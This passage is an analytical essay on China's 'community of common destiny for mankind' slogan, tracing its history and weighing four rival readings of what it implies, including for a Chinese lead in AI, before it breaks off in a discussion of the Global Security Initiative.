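# China's "community of common destiny for mankind": rival interpretations and what they imply about an AI lead

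## Where the slogan comes from and what has been built on it

The "community of common destiny for mankind" (人类命运共同体, *renlei mingyun gongtongti*) is what China's leaders call the overall goal of their foreign policy. Hu Jintao, who led the Chinese Communist Party from 2002 to 2012, brought the phrase into official language. His successor, Xi Jinping, made it central to Chinese diplomacy, and between 2021 and 2025 he launched four "global initiatives" to carry it out, on development, security, civilization and governance. The official English translation is now "community with a shared future for humanity", or "for mankind", although *mingyun* means fate or destiny.

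Chinese officials describe a world of equal, sovereign states that cooperate to everyone's benefit. Some foreign readers see behind this the outline of an order centred on China, others a partial rewriting of the present order, and others little more than a label for policies that China would pursue anyway. Advanced AI gives this disagreement practical importance, because a government with a large lead in AI might be able to act on aims that it can now only declare.

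### Formulations and their rank

The Party calls this kind of slogan a formulation (提法, *tifa*), a fixed wording that the leadership approves and that officials, diplomats and state media then repeat. When a leader adds or drops a word, or moves a phrase up a list, readers inside the system check whether the official line has changed.

A formulation's rank also depends on which documents contain it. A phrase from a few of a leader's speeches ranks well below one in the report that the general secretary delivers to the Party congress every five years. In their introduction to Hu's 2007 report, *高举中国特色社会主义伟大旗帜 为夺取全面建设小康社会新胜利而奋斗*, editors at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, call such reports arguably the most authoritative texts in the Chinese system. After the report, a formulation can enter the Party constitution and then the state constitution. Hu's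 "Scientific Outlook on Development" reached both, and *Annotated Translation* (2018), from NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, gives the dates. Hu set out the doctrine's core in a speech in July 2003, the Party used the term in its recommendations for a five-year plan in 2005, the 2007 congress wrote it into the Party constitution, and the legislature added it to the state constitution in 2018.

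The slogan's high rank shapes what officials say. A Party member can hardly argue in public against a phrase in the Party constitution, and a diplomat will try to work it into speeches and communiqués. Its rank doesn't directly show how much money or effort China puts behind it.

### From Taiwan to mankind

The first prominent use of the term concerned Taiwan rather than mankind. In his report to the 17th Party congress in October 2007, Hu called the 1.3 billion people of the mainland and the 23 million people of Taiwan a *mingyun gongtongti*, a community of destiny joined by blood. He was arguing for reunification, which he said in the same passage was bound to come. English readers could easily miss the term. The translation in China Daily's bilingual *十七大报告全文英汉对照* (2007) omits the noun "community", so the two populations merely "share a common destiny".

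By 2011 officials were applying the phrase to the whole world. In a white paper on "peaceful development" that September, the government wrote that economic globalization had turned the world into a "community of common destiny", according to Xinhua's *China's peaceful development chosen by history* (2011). Nine days later the foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, told a Beijing symposium that China and the world were becoming such a community (*Advance China's Diplomacy amid Peaceful Development*, 2011). Both statements described how trade, capital and travel had tied countries together, so that they would prosper or suffer together.

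Hu added "mankind" in his report to the 18th congress in November 2012. In *Community of Common Destiny for Mankind*, Stella Chen, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies the Party's political language, dates the slogan to this report. That is right for the full phrase, but it leaves out the uses of the shorter one in 2007 and 2011. Hu had the modest aim of raising awareness that human beings share a common destiny, from which he concluded that a country pursuing its own interests should accommodate the legitimate concerns of others. The same report still used the shorter phrase for Taiwan.

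Xi took the phrase abroad on his first foreign trip as president. In *Follow the Trend of the Times and Promote Peace and Development*, a speech at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations on 23 March 2013, Xi (2013) told students that mankind had increasingly "emerged as a community of common destiny". He coupled this observation with demands for equality between large and small countries, no interference in another state's internal affairs, and respect for each people's right to choose its own path of development, saying that only the wearer knows whether the shoe fits. Chen records that in October, at a conference on relations with China's neighbours, Xi told officials to let awareness of the community take root in those countries.

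The verb changed in New York. Addressing the UN General Assembly on 28 September 2015, Xi (2015), in *Working Together to Forge a New Partnership of Win-win Cooperation*, called on states to "create" the community, so that a condition of the world had become a task. He listed five lines of work:

- partnerships between equals, in place of alliances
- a fair security architecture
- open and inclusive development
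- exchange between civilizations
- care for the natural environment

He also brought gifts, among them a ten-year, $1 billion fund for the UN's work and a standby peacekeeping force of 8,000 troops.

Two speeches in Switzerland in January 2017 gave the slogan its widest audience. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, three days before Donald Trump first took office, Xi used it in *Jointly Shoulder Responsibility of Our Times, Promote Global Growth* (2017) to defend economic globalization against protectionism. The next day, at the UN's Geneva office, he devoted a whole speech to it, *Work Together to Build a Community of Shared Future for Mankind* (2017), which remains his fullest early statement of the idea. It turns the five lines of 2015 into five goals: lasting peace, common security, common prosperity, openness and inclusiveness, and a clean and beautiful world. Xi named sovereign equality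 as the most important norm between states, asked the major powers to respect one another's "core interests" (in Chinese usage, the matters on which Beijing refuses to compromise, including Party rule, sovereignty and Taiwan), and promised that China would never seek hegemony or a sphere of influence, however strong its economy became.

### Into two constitutions

The Chinese Communist Party's congress wrote the slogan into the Party constitution on 24 October 2017. The *Resolution on Amending the CCP Constitution* (2017) adds a commitment to "work to build a community with a shared future for mankind". The commitment is in a long list of additions that begins with the Party's absolute leadership over the army and ends with the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi's programme of infrastructure and investment abroad. The congress urged Party members to study, observe, apply and uphold the constitution,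 and said their duties include correcting statements that violate the Party's principles.

The slogan entered the state constitution on 11 March 2018, when the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the amendment by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions. It appears in the Preamble, at the end of a sentence that begins with China's independent foreign policy. Its legal effect is uncertain because, as NPC Observer notes, Chinese scholars disagree on whether the Preamble has legal force. The step mattered more politically. The phrase reached the state constitution less than six years after Hu's 2012 congress report, whereas his Scientific Outlook on Development took almost fifteen years from the first speech on it.

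Later in 2018 Yang Jiechi, by then the Politburo member in charge of foreign affairs, wrote in the Party journal *Seeking Truth* that building the community is "the overall goal of China's foreign affairs work in the New Era". "New Era" is the Party's name for the period of Xi's leadership. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Glossary* quotes Yang's sentence at the head of its entry on the slogan. After Yang's statement, officials could present almost any foreign policy, from a vaccine donation to a border agreement, as a contribution to this goal.

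### "Destiny" becomes "future"

As the phrase rose in rank, its English translation changed while the Chinese stayed the same. The official translators used "community of common destiny" in Moscow in 2013 and "community of shared future for mankind" for the 2015 UN speech. The bilingual text in Xi's *习近平在第70届联合国大会一般性辩论时讲话* (2015) puts the newer English title directly under the original Chinese characters, 人类命运共同体.

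The English wording did not change all at once. A day after the speech, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Attends General Debate of 70th Session* (2015) still had "Community of Shared Mankind Destiny" in its headline. Even the January 2017 meeting in Geneva appears on the United Nations' website under the older wording, as *High Level Meeting on ‘Building the Community of Common Destiny of Mankind’*. The 2018 constitutional clause has at least three English versions: NPC Observer uses a shared future "for mankind", China Daily's *Amendment to the Constitution of the People’s Republic of China* (2018) uses "for humanity", and the text at the USC US-China Institute uses "a human community with a shared future".

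The translators' reason for dropping "destiny" has to be inferred. Chen suggests that Chinese officials came to see how the word sounded abroad. It implies that the outcome is inevitable, and next to talk of common prosperity it could recall older projects of expansion. (Japan called its wartime empire a "Co-Prosperity Sphere".) She considers "future" a poor translation of *mingyun* and prefers the literal "destiny". The two English words differ in force, since people can choose a future but not a destiny. But the new translation isn't evidence of a change in policy, because the wording for Chinese audiences stayed the same.

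### The older ideas underneath

Most of the slogan's content predates Xi's leadership. The Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which go back to a 1954 agreement between China and India, are respect for one another's sovereignty and territory, non-aggression, non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. In Geneva, Xi listed them with the Peace of Westphalia and the UN Charter among the norms that should guide building the community. They come before the slogan in the same sentence of the state constitution, and the legislators who amended it in 2018 left them unchanged.

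The second source is Hu's "harmonious world". The Center for Strategic Translation traces it to a speech Hu gave in 2003 at the Moscow institute where Xi would speak ten years later. By December 2005 the idea had its own chapter in a government white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's Peaceful Development Road* (2005). Hu wanted to improve on existing arrangements in politics, security, economic development, culture and the environment. Xi's five lines of 2015 and his five goals of 2017 cover the same five fields. In his 2011 speech, Yang spoke of the Five Principles, the harmonious world and the community of common destiny within a few minutes, and gave no sign that he saw any tension between them.

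How much Xi changed is therefore debatable. Josef Gregory Mahoney, a politics professor in Shanghai who defends the slogan, reports in *China's concept of a shared future* (2023) that scholars see it as a sign of China's shift from a nation-centred to a more global foreign policy. Chen sees it as the traditional policy of sovereignty, territorial integrity and non-interference, restated in a new vocabulary of shared development. The constitutional text fits Chen's account better because it adds the new goal to the old principles without replacing any of them, but Mahoney can point to the wide range of activity that Xi has since put under the phrase. The classical idea of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", is another possible ancestor of the slogan, but it matters mainly to those who read the slogan as a plan for a China-centred order.

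### The four global initiatives

For its first eight years as a global slogan, the phrase had goals but no programme of its own, only a loose connection with the Belt and Road. Xi then announced four initiatives in four years.

**The Global Development Initiative (GDI)** came first. Xi proposed it in a video address to the UN General Assembly on 21 September 2021. Its stated aim is to speed up work on the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, and its priorities include poverty, food, health, climate and the digital economy. It takes up the slogan's goal of common prosperity.

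Xi announced **the Global Security Initiative (GSI)** on 21 April 2022 at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference in Hainan, eight weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security", a phrase he had used at the UN in 2015, and for attention to every country's legitimate security concerns. It opposes bloc confrontation and unilateral sanctions. The GSI is the part of the "community of common destiny" that deals with common security.

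**The Global Civilization Initiative (GCI)** dates from 15 March 2023, when Xi addressed leaders of foreign political parties at a meeting that the Chinese Communist Party hosted in Beijing. It corresponds to the Geneva speech's goal of an open and inclusive world, and asks states to respect the diversity of civilizations, expand cultural exchange and refrain from imposing their own values on others. It also affirms "common values of humanity", which Xi had listed in New York in 2015 as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom, but it lets each country decide how to realize them.

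Xi presented the last of the initiatives, the **Global Governance Initiative (GGI)**, on 1 September 2025 in Tianjin, at an enlarged summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a grouping of Eurasian states. It has five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and practical results. *China's Vision for World Order*, by Manoj Kewalramani, an Indian analyst of Chinese politics, places the launch in the context of sharper rivalry with Washington and the turn in American policy under Trump's second presidency. The GGI returns to the first of the 2015 lines, relations between equal states, and extends it to the reform of international institutions. The environment, the fifth line, has no initiative of its own; climate and green development come under the GDI.

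State media present the four initiatives as parts of one design. Beijing Review (2025), an official weekly, described them as Xi's answer to a series of "deficits" in world affairs, including one of trust, and as joint contributions to the community. This account is partly hindsight, since Xi announced the initiatives one at a time, each on an occasion that suited it.

The leadership has since written the connection into its planning. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026 and which runs to 2030, commits the government to help build the community by implementing all four initiatives. The Party's draft recommendations of October 2025 contained the same commitment. *Decoding China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the American Foreign Policy Research Institute, reports that the passage on the community moved from chapter 60 of 61 in the draft to chapter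 24 of 62 in the final plan, and interprets the move as a dramatic rise in priority. Order matters in Party texts, but the final plan is twice as long as the draft, and the chapter may also have moved because the drafters rearranged the subjects around it.

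## Four readings of the slogan and what each would lead us to expect

The slogan appears in two constitutions and a five-year plan, so Chinese officials know it matters, but its inclusion doesn't settle what kind of world they are supposed to build. Lim and Ikenberry, in *China and the logic of illiberal hegemony*, ask whether China will reform the rules of the Western-led order from inside or build an order of its own. A third possibility is that the slogan may commit China to no particular order, and a fourth is that Beijing may mean what it says about cooperation between equals. Few supporters of these readings set out their arguments in numbered steps, and several hold parts of more than one.

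### An order centred on China

In November 2026 the Hindustan Times reprinted an Economist article, *Xi Jinping’s plan for a China-centric world order*, whose title sums up the most alarmed reading. Liza Tobin, then a China specialist working for the US government, made an early case for it in *Xi’s Vision for Transforming Global Governance* (2018). Nadège Rolland of the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, developed it in *China’s Vision for a New World Order* (2020). Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung, who teach in London, argue for it in *The Political Thought of Xi Jinping* (2024) and in a 2026 book on China's global strategy, which they summarize in *Insights Interview with Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung*. Their common argument runs roughly as follows:

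1. Xi intends to make China the world's leading power by the middle of the century, and the community is his name for the order that would go with this.
2. China is now strong enough to act on old objections to American alliances and to the promotion of democracy.
3. It uses loans, infrastructure, partnerships and diplomacy at the UN to draw other states towards it, above all developing ones.
4. States that depend on China find it costly to oppose it, so they defer to it on what it cares about most while keeping their formal sovereignty.
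5. The community, if China succeeds in building it, will therefore be a Sinocentric order.

Tobin cites a change of wording as evidence of growing assertiveness. Chinese leaders used to say that China would "actively participate" in reforming global governance. In June 2018 Xi told a foreign affairs conference that China should take an active part in *leading* the reform. He had already said in February 2017 that China should "guide" the international community towards a new world order. ChinaFile's *Is The Trump Era Really The Xi Era?* (2017) called this and a parallel remark on security his most assertive statements up to then on China's international role.

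Her example of pressure on a partner is Britain. In January 2018 China's ambassador in London wrote warmly of a "Golden Era" between the two countries. That September a British warship sailed near the Paracel Islands, which China occupies in the South China Sea, and the state-controlled China Daily warned Britain to stop helping the United States there if it wanted progress on a trade deal after Brexit.

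Supporters of this reading disagree about how far the order would reach. Tobin foresees a global network of partnerships around China in place of American alliances. Rolland expects a "partial, loose, and malleable hegemony". It would be partial because it would cover a sphere of influence, mostly in the developing world, and loose because Beijing wouldn't govern other countries directly. It would be malleable because any state could belong, whatever its region or ideology, if it respected China's predominance.

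Tsang and Cheung say Xi has a global design, but deny that he wants to take over the American role, which brings expensive duties such as policing. In their view, he wants China to be recognized as the pre-eminent power, and aims to achieve this by winning over developing countries, which form a majority at the UN, and by taking Taiwan by 2050. He would take Taiwan by pressure if possible and by force if necessary, to show that the United States can't protect its friends. In *Where Is China Heading under Xi Jinping?*, Tsang (2025) describes the bargain with developing countries, which support China at the UN and on Taiwan in return for development loans and an assurance that autocratic governments will be safe.

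No Chinese leader has described such an order, and David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan conclude from official texts that China's aims are limited. Rolland conceded the lack of an explicit description in 2020, when she told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that outsiders could outline the order only with "some degree of informed speculation". But she argues that leaders can have a vision without publishing it. Her institute spent more than a year reading official statements and Chinese scholarship, then looked for the same features in seven case studies of Chinese practice. This is a reasonable way to study a closed system, but scholars write many things that leaders ignore. And if Beijing's denials count as concealment, no official text could count against the reading, so the case for it has to rest on what China does.

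### Does the slogan depend on *tianxia*?

Tsang and Cheung believe that Xi's historical model is *tianxia*, "all under heaven", which could mean the Chinese empire, its sphere of influence or the whole world. In the idealized version, China was so rich and advanced that other countries chose to look to it for guidance. *A world captured by China*, a review of their 2026 book in Engelsberg Ideas, describes how, in practice, neighbouring states sent tribute and acknowledged the emperor's superiority, received gifts worth more than the tribute, and usually ran their own affairs. Tsang and Cheung stress that the empire also used or threatened force to keep these states obedient.

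The philosopher Zhao Tingyang has done most to turn *tianxia* into a modern theory. He argues that a world of separate states, each maximizing its own interest, can't escape conflict, so political thought should take the whole world as its unit and leave nobody outside as a natural enemy. Jyrki Kallio of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs writes in *Xi Jinping thought and China's future foreign policy* (2018) that Zhao wants governments to minimize mutual hostility before they maximize their own gains, because on the Confucian view a person or a state exists only in relation to others. Zhao calls this "relational rationality" and says that the early Zhou dynasty, some three thousand years ago, proved that lasting peace is possible.

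William Callahan, a scholar of international relations, replied in a 2008 article, *Chinese Visions of World Order*, that Zhao offers a new hegemony in place of the old one. Somebody has to decide what is good for all under heaven, and Callahan thought this would bring back the hierarchy of the Chinese empire and leave little room for people who want to stay different. Kallio adds that the historical system was stable only while everyone accepted their place in it and the centre was too strong to challenge.

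Some Chinese writers connect *tianxia* with Xi's policy. In a January 2018 article discussed by Kallio, Qiang Shigong, a law professor at Peking University, wrote that Xi was constructing a global order based on *tianxia*, with the tributary system as its international law. Xi used the classical phrase *tianxia wei gong* at the UN in 2015, and his translators rendered it as "a world truly shared by all". But other Chinese texts trace the slogan to different sources. Beijing Review derives it from traditional beliefs such as harmony and the unity of humans and nature, while a Chinese scholarly article, *How Can a Community with A Shared Future for Mankind Connect* (2022), ties it to the traditional cultures of "various countries".

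Chinese policy supports the connection to *tianxia* less than the rhetoric does. A *tianxia* order would have soft borders and room for many peoples, so Kallio proposed three tests. On Taiwan, Beijing accepts only full incorporation and rules out a confederation. In Xinjiang, it has used re-education campaigns to impose one national identity on minorities. In the South China Sea, its claim was still vague when he wrote, and a precise maritime boundary would have shown a preference for hard borders. On the first two tests at least, China behaves like a nation-state with firm views about its territory.

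The slogan does not need *tianxia*, since the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence already include sovereign equality, non-interference and mutual benefit. The Sinocentric reading does not need it either. Rolland finds that Chinese scholars borrow imperial models, but she traces the vision itself to Leninist ideas of power and domination. Only Tsang and Cheung's version would be weaker without *tianxia*, which helps explain why they expect Beijing to be content with recognition and to mostly leave other countries alone.

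### The same institutions with different norms

A state can support the United Nations and still want it to stand for something else. Kewalramani builds his account of China on this distinction and calls it a "selective revisionist" power. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution in Washington, reaches a similar view in *China’s Great Power Vision Comes into Focus* (2026). The argument has five steps:

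1. An international order consists of institutions, such as the UN and the World Trade Organization (WTO), and of the norms that they apply.
2. China gains from the institutions, which give it a permanent seat on the Security Council and help it to trade.
3. Universal human rights and the promotion of democracy threaten the Party's rule, and American alliances stand in the way of China's territorial claims.
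4. Changing the norms costs less and risks less than replacing the institutions.
5. China will therefore keep the institutions and rewrite the norms.

Much of the rewriting gives familiar words new meanings. In Kewalramani's examples, a government counts as democratic if it delivers development, whether or not it holds free elections, and human rights belong first to the state and the community. Hass expects Beijing to steer the UN away from investigating abuses of individual rights and towards settling disputes between states. Chatham House, the British think tank, describes the aim as pursuing the Westphalian principles of sovereignty and non-interference in the name of the community of common destiny.

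China applies even those principles selectively. Kewalramani notes that the GSI's phrase about every country's "legitimate security concerns" weakens Ukraine's right to choose its own allies, and that China's economic corridor through Pakistan crosses territory that India claims. China also doesn't want to pay for an alternative to the American leadership it criticizes, according to Yu Jie, a specialist in Chinese foreign policy whom Hass cites.

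This reading may not be a real rival to the Sinocentric one. Tsang and Cheung also say that China will transform the existing order from within, and Hass thinks that Beijing is content to accumulate power until others broadly recognize it as leader of a new political order. For the next few years, the two readings lead us to expect much the same behaviour. They differ over how far China will revise the order. If the revision is selective, China should go on accepting rules that bind it, except where they touch its core interests. If it is a step towards general deference to China, China should accept fewer such rules as its power grows.

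Kewalramani's examples fit selective revision better. China supports restoring the WTO's appeals body and takes part in its interim substitute, but it declared the 2016 arbitration ruling on the South China Sea "null and void". Still, China is a large exporter, so a system of trade rules suits it. A ruling that hurt China on a matter outside its core interests would be a harder test.

### A label for existing policies

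When Kallio examined the slogan in 2018, he found that it had "no concrete manifestations on the global scale". A sceptic can build a general argument on that remark:

1. Most of the slogan's content is older than Xi, and China would pursue most of the policies now gathered under it in any case.
2. The wording is so broad that almost nobody can object to it, and each partner can fill it with its own priorities.
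3. The slogan's high rank rewards officials for attaching it to whatever they are doing.
4. The slogan therefore brings China prestige and gives its policies a common name, but it doesn't decide what China does.

No single writer defends all of this. Kallio himself believed that China was building a *regional* community through the Belt and Road, and that its final goal was a China-led order. Part of the second premise comes from the political scientist Chuchu Zhang, who writes that foreign governments and local authorities interpret the phrase according to their own needs, whether growth, infrastructure or regional security. Sophie Cheung (not Tsang's co-author) analysed speeches by Chinese leaders from 2014 to 2019. In *China's Vision for Global Governance* (2020), she treats the slogan as a "strategic narrative", a story that presents China as a responsible member of the present order.

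According to an article at Policy Forum, the immediate trigger for the slogan was China's dispute with Southeast Asian states over the South China Sea, after which Beijing urgently needed to mend relations. With Western countries, which it distrusted, China spoke of a "community of common interests" instead. If officials choose the wording to suit the audience, the slogan is at least partly branding.

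Tobin warns against stopping there. She calls the slogan one of the Party's "banner terms" and argues that such terms reveal strategic intentions. A sceptic can reply that officials must repeat a banner term but may not have to act on it. But Kallio's remark predates all four global initiatives, so anyone who repeats it today has to show that the initiatives are also mostly labels. The only way to settle this is to check which clauses, money, staff and penalties would not exist without the initiatives.

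### A cooperative order of equals

Beijing's own account is more systematic than its critics sometimes allow. Mwangi (2026), in *Why President Xi’s vision matters for a changing world*, a column published by Xinhua, gives each formulation a job. The "common values" are its moral foundation, the four initiatives give strategic guidance for building the community, and the Belt and Road is a platform for practical cooperation. As an argument, which the government restated in a white paper in June 2026, it goes like this:

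1. Countries depend on one another so closely that none can be safe or prosperous alone.
2. The present system serves them badly because a few strong states dominate it.
3. All states are equal in sovereignty, whatever their size or political system, and should write the rules together.
4. China proposes such a system without seeking hegemony, so its rise threatens nobody.
5. States should therefore build the community together, and China can lead by proposal and example.

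Xi likes to make these points with images. Xinhua's *Reading Xi's vision for global governance through metaphors* (2026) reports that he told an audience on a cruise ship in Papua New Guinea in 2018 that they were all "fellow passengers in the same boat". At the 2026 summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, he compared a world without rules to a crossroads without traffic lights.

The Chinese scholars Yan Xuetong and Sun Xuefeng report more specifically in *The Desired Global Order from Beijing's Perspective* (2026) that Beijing wants a security order without military alliances, varying standards for judging whether a form of government is legitimate, and an open world economy without "decoupling". Each of these would plainly benefit China but could also benefit other countries, so self-interest alone doesn't refute the reading.

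China's behaviour towards weaker or uncooperative states is a bigger problem. Hass points out that Beijing has never condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a violation of sovereignty. In a 2026 dispute with Japan, China applied military pressure, detained Japanese businesspeople and restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. Tobin sees another contradiction between Beijing's promise to respect every country's choice of path and its claim to speak for developing countries as a group.

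Wang and Zhang's *Three Dimensions to Understand "a Global Community of Shared Future"* offers one possible defence by treating the community as a process rather than a fixed state. Present lapses would then not count against it, but this defence is untestable because no other evidence would count against it either. A defender could also say that equality never required concessions on core interests, which Beijing regards as its own affair. That version is testable, but it comes close to the definition of a Sinocentric order, in which other states keep their sovereignty and defer to China on what it cares about most. The distinction between the two depends on how long the list of core interests is and whether it grows.

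Chinese foreign policy thinkers are less confident that a new order is coming than official prose suggests. Mark Leonard, director of the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports in *A New World Disorder?* (2026), an excerpt from a 2024 book, that they expect a long period of disorder and put little effort into designing a China-led order. He says they want China to survive the turmoil and win over countries that dislike choosing sides. Wang Jisi of Peking University told him that Beijing prefers proposing abstract principles because it expects no country to oppose them.

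This seems to conflict with Rolland's finding that the party-state, helped by scholars, is doing substantial research on what a China-led order would entail. The two can be partly reconciled, since a government may want a higher position without having drawn up the rules that would go with it. Scholars' silence is also weak evidence about leaders' plans, because Leonard shows that Chinese academics follow official cues closely. They published very few articles on the "great changes unseen in a century" before the Party adopted that phrase in 2017, and about 3,700 in 2018 alone. They may have written few detailed plans for a new order because no leader has asked for them. Leonard also notes that military preparations over Taiwan are too sensitive to feature much in their debates. His evidence counts most against a detailed master plan, which the Sinocentric reading doesn't require.

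### What order China seeks, and why

Much of the disagreement between these readings confuses what kind of order Beijing wants with why it wants it. The two main motives in the literature are regime security, meaning the wish to keep the Party in power, and ambition, meaning the wish for national greatness or for influence over the world's development.

Tsang and Cheung argue that Xi's doctrine and his aspirations for China count for more than the ordinary calculation of power between states, but that all of these give way if they conflict with keeping Xi and the Party in power. Friso Stevens, of the University of Helsinki, adopts Tsang's framework in *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy, with Xi Jinping’s Politics in Command* (2025), but he describes a strategy to regain regional primacy by 2049, whereas Tsang and Cheung describe a global order.

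Regime security fits all four readings. A Party that fears foreign pressure would be safest in a Sinocentric order, where nobody dared to criticize it. It would also gain if the UN stopped investigating human rights, or if every state kept strictly to non-interference. Even a slogan without content can help at home by showing citizens that the world respects their leader. There is plenty of evidence that the Party worries about its survival, but it does little to show which reading is right.

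Evidence of ambition counts against reading the slogan as only a label, because a leadership that wants greatness is unlikely to settle for one. The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping's "New Era"* finds that Xi has announced objectives for China, for world socialism and for human society, in language that has grown more sweeping over time. This ambition is compatible with the other three readings, since its aim could be changed norms, regional primacy or global pre-eminence.

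Motive matters more for predicting how the design will change. If Beijing mainly wants safety, it might stop once the threats to Party rule recede. It might also conclude that it is never safe while a rival could overtake it, and then go as far as it would out of ambition. The same uncertainty would apply if China gained an AI lead, meaning an advantage over all rivals in the most capable systems, because the lead would reduce the outside pressure that now limits its choices.

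### How a label can become a programme

Branding also differs from the other readings because it describes how Beijing uses the phrase rather than the order Beijing wants. A phrase can begin as a label and later change what officials do. Rolland takes the slogan very seriously as a guide to Chinese aims, but in 2018 still described it as one of Xi's favourite "diplospeak" phrases, which he had used more than a hundred times in public speeches.

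Suppose a ministry plans a hospital abroad and later lists it under the GDI. The initiative has changed only the hospital's description. But if the ministry then sets up a fund for more such projects because its superiors want results for the initiative, the GDI has changed what the ministry does. Staff and partner organizations now have a reason to keep the fund going, and foreign governments learn which words to use in their applications. An article in China Daily (2025) claims that the slogan has already made this kind of change, from a conceptual proposition to a "well-conceived system" with practical outcomes. The claim is self-serving, but it can be checked for each project by asking what would have happened without the slogan.

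The slogan can have effects before any money arrives. The Diplomat's *What China Wants With Global Governance* (2025) warns against dismissing it as empty, because it appeals to many audiences who share China's complaints about Western double standards. A diplomat who wins their support for a vague phrase has gained something, even if the phrase commits China to nothing. Branding then helps selective revision, because repeated wording is one way norms change.

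The slogan may also be a programme in one place and a brand in another. Kallio saw real construction in Central and Southeast Asia when he could find nothing concrete at the global level. We therefore can't infer what the phrase means in Geneva from evidence in Laos or Kazakhstan, or conclude from a vague speech in Geneva that it is empty everywhere.

### What to look for

The predictions in the table are derived from the premises of each reading. Proponents of these readings have seldom made forecasts this specific, least of all about AI. UN wording can distinguish branding from selective revision if Beijing is willing to give up its slogan and keep the substance, but it hardly distinguishes selective revision from a Sinocentric order. Spending tests whether the slogan is more than a label. The row on how China treats states that refuse is the most informative, because all four readings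 are consistent with China being generous to its friends.

| | Sinocentric order | Selective revision | Diplomatic branding | Cooperative order of equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UN wording** | Beijing promotes its own phrases and treats their adoption as acceptance of Chinese leadership. | Beijing wants sovereignty and development placed above individual rights, with or without the slogan. | Beijing wants the slogan in the text and cares little about what follows from it. | Beijing negotiates the wording and drops the slogan when others object. |
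| **Spending** | Money goes where it creates dependence or wins votes, and grows with China's power. | China funds existing institutions and pays extra where this buys influence over norms. | There is little new money, and officials relabel existing projects. | Money follows need, and China carries a share that matches its wealth. |
| **Conditions in agreements** | Partners back China on its core interests and accept ties that are costly to leave. | Partners back China on Taiwan, human rights and sovereignty, and stay free elsewhere. | Texts are vague, and partners write in their own priorities. | Obligations bind both sides equally, without political conditions. |
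| **States that refuse** | China punishes defiance over a list of issues that lengthens as its power grows. | China punishes refusal on core interests, but rejecting the slogan costs little. | Rejecting the slogan has no consequences, and older disputes continue as before. | China accepts refusal and goes on cooperating where it can. |
| **AI** | Others come to rely on Chinese systems, and a lead lets Beijing tie access to deference. | Beijing seeks rules that protect state control, and uses a lead mainly for its core interests. | Declarations bring few shared resources, and rivalry with the United States decides how Beijing uses a lead. | Beijing shares capable systems and accepts limits on its own AI, even when it is ahead. |

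## Evidence from official texts

Beijing has explained the slogan at length, so its own documents are the first place to test the four readings. *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, the Chinese cabinet's press office, covers the slogan as a whole. A second white paper from the same office, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (17 June 2026), deals mainly with the GGI. The Foreign Ministry has also issued shorter papers on single initiatives. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023) lists six commitments and twenty areas for cooperation, and the *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) expands on the GGI's five principles.

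### What the documents reject, keep and leave open

The four papers overlap heavily. All endorse the UN Charter and condemn the conduct of powerful states without naming them, but each leaves something important undefined.

| Document | Rejects | Keeps | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GSI concept paper, February 2023** | Bloc confrontation, "hegemonism" and unilateral sanctions | The UN Charter, with the UN as the main platform for security | Who decides whether a security concern is legitimate |
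| **White paper on the slogan, September 2023** | Alliances, Western "universal values" and any single model of democracy | The international system, which China does not want to dismantle | Which matters count as a country's core interests |
| **GGI concept paper, September 2025** | Outside interference in domestic affairs, double standards and exclusionary arrangements | Existing institutions, with more weight for developing countries | How many votes or seats would change hands |
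| **White paper on governance, June 2026** | Unilateralism, spheres of influence and dominance by a few countries | The UN as the "core" of a single system with one set of rules | Any timetable, and what happens to states that break the rules |

"Hegemonism" is the Party's word for a strong state's domination of others. The 2023 white paper argues that China has no reason to seek it, because hegemony comes before decline and no "iron law" forces a rising power to seek it. It supports this by stating that China has no record of colonization or aggression. That is weak support for a promise not to seek hegemony, since Chinese troops invaded Vietnam in 1979 and the Qing dynasty conquered much of what is now western China.

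The objection to alliances is worded to apply to every country, but it would disadvantage the United States most, because it has dozens of treaty allies. China's only defence treaty is with North Korea, which it promised in 1961 to help if attacked. Neither white paper deals with that treaty when recommending partnerships in place of alliances.

On political systems, the 2023 paper defends the idea, also found in the GCI, that each country may realize democracy and freedom in its own way. It says democracy is not like Coca-Cola, which tastes the same everywhere because one country makes the syrup. By that reasoning, outsiders have no standard for calling a government undemocratic. Yet Beijing makes some of the judgments that it denies to others. The same passage condemns attempts to divide the world into democracies and autocracies as "fake democracy", and the 2026 paper blames disunity and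 turmoil on Western theories, including the idea that democracies don't fight one another.

Support for the UN Charter is the point on which all the papers agree, so their interpretation of it matters. The 2026 paper's examples of the Charter's purposes and principles are peace and security, international cooperation, the peaceful settlement of disputes and restraint in the use of force. They omit respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms, which the Charter's first article also names. The GGI concept paper doesn't mention human rights. The 2026 paper does discuss them elsewhere, and proposes to protect them "through security" and advance them "through development". A list of examples needn't be complete, but this selection is consistent with selective revision.

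The 2023 paper also calls on countries to respect one another's "core interests and major concerns". It neither lists these interests nor gives a procedure for deciding what counts as one, so each government apparently decides for itself, and nothing in the wording stops it from adding more later. The principle is formally equal, but a small state has little power to make others respect the core interests it declares, while China has a great deal.

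### What "indivisible security" would forbid

The GSI concept paper's fourth commitment upholds "the principle of indivisible security", meaning that no country should gain security at the expense of another's. The paper extends this idea, holding that traditional security can't be separated from non-traditional security, security rights from obligations, or security from development.

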